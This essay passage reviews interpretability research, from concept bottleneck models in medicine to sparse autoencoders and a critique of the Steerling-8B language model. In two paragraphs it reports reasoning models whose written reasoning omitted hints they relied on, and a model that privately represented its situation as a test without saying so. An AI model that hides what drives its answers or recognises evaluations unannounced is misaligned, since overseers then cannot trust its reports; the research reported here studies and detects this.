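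Clinicians agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 65.6% of the images where they changed a concept and on 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues think changing concepts helped people adjust their trust to match the model's accuracy. But clinicians may have changed concepts because they already disagreed with the diagnosis. The changes usually made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's diagnosis, whereas the simulated corrections in experiments by Koh and colleagues did improve the model's predictions.

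Furby and colleagues also tested 104 laypeople on the card game blackjack. Showing concepts raised accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. The overall improvement was significant (p = 0.042), but each group had only about 13 people.

Other research on skin cancer has compared explainable systems with conventional AI that gives no such explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations significantly increased dermatologists' trust and confidence. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, also reports a gain in accuracy. These comparisons don't show whether a built-in explanation would be better than a post-hoc one.

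Results also vary among clinicians. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) studied ten sonographers who estimated the age of a fetus with a prototype-based model, and emphasizes how much the sonographers differed in trust, reliance and performance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Three of those 11 still reported some over-reliance or similar bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

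Clinicians often judge an explanation by whether it agrees with what they already think. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) observed kidney specialists and obstetricians using a system that displays a patient's risk over time and the most important features. The clinicians consistently compared the system's reasons with their own understanding of the patient. Novices used the explanations to structure their thinking, while experts used them to challenge the system. This check can't catch an explanation that is plausible but doesn't reflect how the model made its prediction.

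## Can large language models be built to explain themselves?

Radiologists can list ten things to look for in an X-ray of a knee, but nobody can write such a list for a large language model, which may have to discuss knees, tax law and football in one conversation. An additive model won't work either, because the effect of a word depends on the words around it. The output is also a long series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, instead of a single grade. A typical model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more.

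Built-in explanations of language models therefore reveal less than a rule list does. They make only part of the computation readable, so how they compare with post-hoc methods depends on which part.

### Explaining a finished language model

A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, the hidden state, which every layer updates. A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to detect a concept in the hidden state, much as TCAV does in image networks. A successful probe for "medicine" shows that the hidden state contains information about medicine, but the model may not use it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites experiments in which probes detected features that the model did not use, and others in which they recovered information even from randomized representations.

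A direction in the hidden state may not have a single meaning either. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he adds it to the hidden state. He also found two vectors that each steer towards their own task but steer towards an unrelated one when added together. He trained the vectors to do this, so ordinary probes may behave better. But his results show that a direction's name isn't enough to predict what it will do.

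A sparse autoencoder finds directions without a list of concepts. It approximates each hidden state x as a sum of a few directions d from a large learned set:

x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the activations z to zero. People or software then name each direction after the texts that activate it most. The objective does not depend on what the language model does with x afterwards.

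*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on invented data with 3,200 known true features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them, although the reconstructions explained 71% of the variance. The fourth design recovered 43%.

The team then trained sparse autoencoders on real language models, along with versions in which either the directions or the activation patterns stayed at or near random values.

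| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Features that software can describe | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the usual tests don't guarantee that the features of sparse autoencoders are the model's own. The results don't show that the features are meaningless, because the partly random versions still learned something. If the directions were fixed, for example, training could still adjust when each one was activated.

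Reconstruction sometimes separates sparse autoencoders from random directions more clearly. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to a transformer that models how patients' diseases progress. The autoencoder left 0.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 67% for random directions. Yet the random directions scored higher on some measures of how closely features matched particular contexts.

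*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that the result also depends on chance, since changing only the random starting weights changes which features appear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the wider subspaces are more stable than the individual features, so two training runs can find similar subspaces but divide them into different features. This is reassuring about the method in general, but less so about whether a particular named feature is real.

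A feature found in one kind of text may not generalize to another. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 case in which a "refusal" feature that researchers identified from chat conversations did not work on ordinary web text. The paper also describes a hypothetical translation model whose training data mention only male doctors. A neuron that selects masculine words could represent "doctor" or "male", and no example from those data can show which. The engineer has the same problem if the hospital tag and bone spurs always appear together.

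### The model's own account

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may leave out what determined the answer, even though it resembles a built-in explanation because the model produces it and each new token depends on the text so far.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did in 39%. Most of the written explanations therefore omitted a shortcut the model had used. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

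A post-hoc method has since revealed a similar omission. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers corroborated the finding with other methods. In a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents that used the descriptions found the problem more often than agents that used other methods, sometimes without seeing the model's training data.

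This is some of the best evidence that post-hoc explanations can reveal something the model's own text leaves out. But training rewards descriptions only for allowing a good reconstruction, not for being true, so each finding needs separate confirmation.

### How Steerling-8B works

Guide Labs, which calls itself a "product-focused research company", builds the explanation into the model instead. Julius Adebayo, its co-founder and chief executive, led the experiments with planted shortcuts in X-rays. Those experiments gave him good reason to doubt post-hoc methods, but his company also has a commercial interest in an alternative. Its main product so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

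The company first needed a list of concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, its June 2026 technical report, describes the procedure:

1. Software split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model tagged each passage with its topics, purpose and tone. This gave about 14 million different tags.
2. Software grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded incoherent ones, and merged near-duplicates. The final library has 33,732 concepts, such as "Fire behavior and resistance".
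3. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts to passages and labelled a collection of 1.5 trillion tokens.

Steerling itself trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Just before choosing each token, it splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = k + u + r

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the labelled concepts, u is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 unlabelled concepts, and r is the residual, whatever remains. For any one token, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts are active. If w is the list of output weights for a candidate token, then the token's score is

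score = k · w + u · w + r · w

Since k and u are sums, the score divides exactly into one contribution per concept plus a contribution from the residual.

Training teaches the model to predict text and detect the labelled concepts. A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not where, so the software combines the predictions for individual tokens. If the concept has a probability of 0.5 at one token, 0.6 at another and zero elsewhere, its probability for the passage is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The unlabelled concepts learn to reconstruct what the labelled ones leave out, much as a sparse autoencoder would. Training also discourages overlap between the two sets and randomly drops the residual so that the model relies on it less.

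In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model recommends diversifying. The concepts that contribute most to part of the answer include "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". These describe what the passage is about but hardly explain why the model advises against the plan. The technical report acknowledges that most of its concepts describe the content of passages. The same topic can appear in good or bad advice, so it isn't evidence for the advice in the way that a "bone spur" is evidence for a knee model's grade.

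### What the concepts cost

To measure how the concept layer affects performance, Guide Labs trained small language models with and without it, using two designs. One predicts text from left to right, and the other, which Steerling uses, fills in masked tokens within a block. In both designs, the models with the concept layer had a slightly higher loss, and the gap didn't grow with more compute. All four of the company's interpretability measures improved as the models grew.

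The largest of these training runs used about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, while Steerling used 7.6 × 10²², nearly 250 times as many. Extrapolating from the small runs gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is a fairly good forecast, but it doesn't show how much the concepts increase the loss at that size. To measure that, the company would need to compare Steerling with an equally large model trained in the same way without concepts.

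The report instead compares Steerling with other companies' models on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. The last column below leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Training compute (Steerling = 1) | Average score | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
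| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

Guide Labs says Steerling is within about 10% of these models on average and ahead of those trained with comparable amounts of computing. Its score is about 11% below their average, which is respectable for a model that used at most half as much computing. The second claim is weaker. LLaDA, which also fills in masked text, used about twice as much computing as Steerling and scored 10 points higher. Steerling's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, where its score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 in a final stage of training that included more mathematics.

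The models were also trained on different data, so the table can't show how much of any difference is due to the concepts. Steerling is far smaller than today's leading models, so its makers are extrapolating when they say a leading model could use the same design.

### Where the exact explanation stops

The contributions explain only the last step. The hidden state comes from 32 transformer layers that nobody can read. Suppose a hospital used Steerling to grade arthritis from radiologists' written notes. The explanation for the word "severe" might show a large contribution from a concept for joint disease, even if the transformer had activated that concept because of the hospital's name at the top of the page. Concept bottleneck models for images have the same limitation. The technical report acknowledges that inherent interpretability doesn't mean people can understand the entire model.

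One of Steerling's two further kinds of explanation could help here. It scores the words of the prompt with integrated gradients, using a masked token as the baseline. Steerling's training includes masked tokens, which answers the objection that removing words creates unnatural inputs. The report also says that the path from the baseline to the real word stays within states familiar from training. This seems doubtful, because training replaces whole tokens and doesn't include blends of a mask and a word. A simpler check is to mask the hospital's name and run the model again. This test is more trustworthy for Steerling than for an ordinary left-to-right model because of how Steerling was trained, but someone still has to suspect that the name matters.

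The other kind of explanation retrieves training passages that resemble the output. When Guide Labs announced the model in February, in *Steerling-8B* (2026), it said that these data "drove the output". The later technical report claims only that the passages are similar to the output, not that they influenced it.

Even for the last step, exactness proves less than it seems to. The residual is defined as h − k − u, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state, whatever the concepts are. Suppose h = (2, 1) and w = (1, 1), which gives a score of 3. These two decompositions are both exact:

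| | Concept's part | Residual | Concept's contribution | Residual's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible concept | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Arbitrary vector | (0.2, 2.0) | (1.8, −1.0) | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The arbitrary vector even gets more of the credit. The case for Steerling therefore has to rest on how training shapes the concepts, not on the sum being correct.

### Right labels, wrong reasons?

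Training on concept labels may also produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful. Because training rewards the model for activating "medicine" on medical text, the model may learn to activate the right label while computing its output from other parts of the hidden state.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* answers with five conditions that a built-in explanation must meet:

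- **Nativeness:** the concepts are part of the computation that produces the output.
- **Agreement:** the explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a concept.
- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for such changes.
- **Interpretation:** each concept's description fits what the model's variable encodes.
- **Coverage:** the concepts account for enough of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

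These are good conditions. They would rule out a label that has no effect, and they distinguish a variable's effect from its meaning. If a "sports" variable also encodes gender, changing it may have exactly the predicted effect even though its description is incomplete. This problem, called leakage, violates only the condition on interpretation.

Steerling satisfies agreement by algebra if someone edits a concept in the last step and keeps the residual fixed. If the software recalculated the residual after the edit, the residual would cancel the change. But when Guide Labs steers the model, it also adds the concept's vector in earlier layers, where no formula predicts the effect.

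The company tested steering on 72 random concepts. A language model rated how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well it read, each from 0 to 2. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either one is low.

| | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering after the main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
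| Steering after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main training, steering worked less well overall than describing the concept in the prompt. About a third of the concepts, mostly less frequent ones, never became active, however strongly the researchers injected them. Guide Labs explains that the model had not been trained with injected concepts, which violates validity. It then trained the model to activate injected concepts and choose words associated with them. Steering scores improved, and an experiment on the same kind of training found no loss of general ability.

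Injecting the vectors now clearly affects the output, which partly answers the objection. But training created some of that effect by rewarding the model for responding to injections, so the model may not rely on the same concepts when nobody is steering it. In the medical example, strengthening "joint disease" might reliably make the model write about joints, but that wouldn't show whether the hospital's name had activated the concept.

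### What people recognize in the concepts

Guide Labs also tested whether people understand the concept names. Nine people reviewed 100 concepts, typically three people per concept. For each concept, they saw only the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. They judged that the words formed a recognizable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27%, and an incoherent one in 17%.

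In a second stage, eight people rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the library's names averaged 3.98, names written by other participants averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that a language model can name a group of passages about as well as people can.

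It is only indirect evidence about Steerling, though, because the words came from the labelled text, not from the model. To check the model's own vectors, the researchers had a language model rate how well each concept's name matched the tokens its vector favours most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. Guide Labs also reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting labelled concepts in new text. Both results suggest that the vectors have roughly the right topics. Neither test would detect extra information in a concept's activation, such as the gender hidden in "sports".

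### How much of the prediction goes through concepts?

The technical report puts the concepts' share of the prediction at 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for the residual. This is an average of

(|k · w| + |u · w|) / (|k · w| + |u · w| + |r · w|)

The numerator of the 87.6% figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so the figure is not the share that a person can read by name. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents 50 of the unlabelled concepts and argues that many of them make sense to people. But working out what these concepts mean after training is post-hoc explanation. Guide Labs criticizes post-hoc methods on the same page because a model's activations can be divided up in infinitely many ways, and it isn't obvious why the unlabelled part of Steerling would escape this criticism.

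Using absolute values can also overstate the concepts' contribution. If the labelled concepts add 10 to a score, the unlabelled ones subtract 9, and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 95%, even though the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

Removing the residual tests more directly whether most of the useful information passes through the concepts. Guide Labs reports that dropping it from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks, which supports that claim. But training without a residual from the start lowered accuracy in an experiment with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense where guessing gives 25%, accuracy levelled off at around 31% without the residual and 36% with it, so the company kept the residual.

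An earlier paper, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), describes the design without a residual. Only the two sums of concepts reach the output, and the accuracy curves of models with and without concepts almost overlap. This is hard to reconcile with the later experiment unless other details also changed. The later result suggests that requiring a complete explanation in concepts lowers accuracy much more than requiring a nearly complete one.

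### Smaller vocabularies and fewer connections

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues used a method closer to the original bottleneck. For classification, they have ChatGPT suggest concepts for the task, train a language model to score each text on those concepts, and predict the label from the scores with a sparse linear layer. The accuracy is competitive with that of ordinary classifiers. A person can read the whole list of concepts and delete a suspicious one, as with image models.

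For generating text, they add unlabelled units beside the concepts, since a few concepts can't represent everything a sentence needs. They also train these units not to encode the concepts, so that changing a concept has more effect on the text. The main drawback is limited coverage. According to the technical report, the concepts for a collection of news articles were categories such as sport and business, which are far too narrow for a general model. Steerling's much larger library is meant to solve this problem, but its 33,732 concepts are harder to review than a short list.

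To make the transformer itself readable, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on computer code while forcing almost all of the weights to be zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others (*Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, 2025). For simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they removed every part of the model that the task didn't require and traced the steps through the remaining circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the equivalent circuits in ordinary models with similar loss.

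This approach addresses the part that Steerling leaves opaque. If a small model used a hospital's name as a shortcut, its circuit might show the connection from the name to the answer. But people must still work out what each unit does, and the sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also found it difficult to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than a useful general-purpose model has.

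Ordinary models may be easier to interpret than this work assumes. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual neurons in standard language models are sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable. If this holds widely, researchers could trace circuits in existing models without sparse training. The descriptions would still be post-hoc, so researchers would have to check them by changing the neurons and seeing whether the output changes as predicted.
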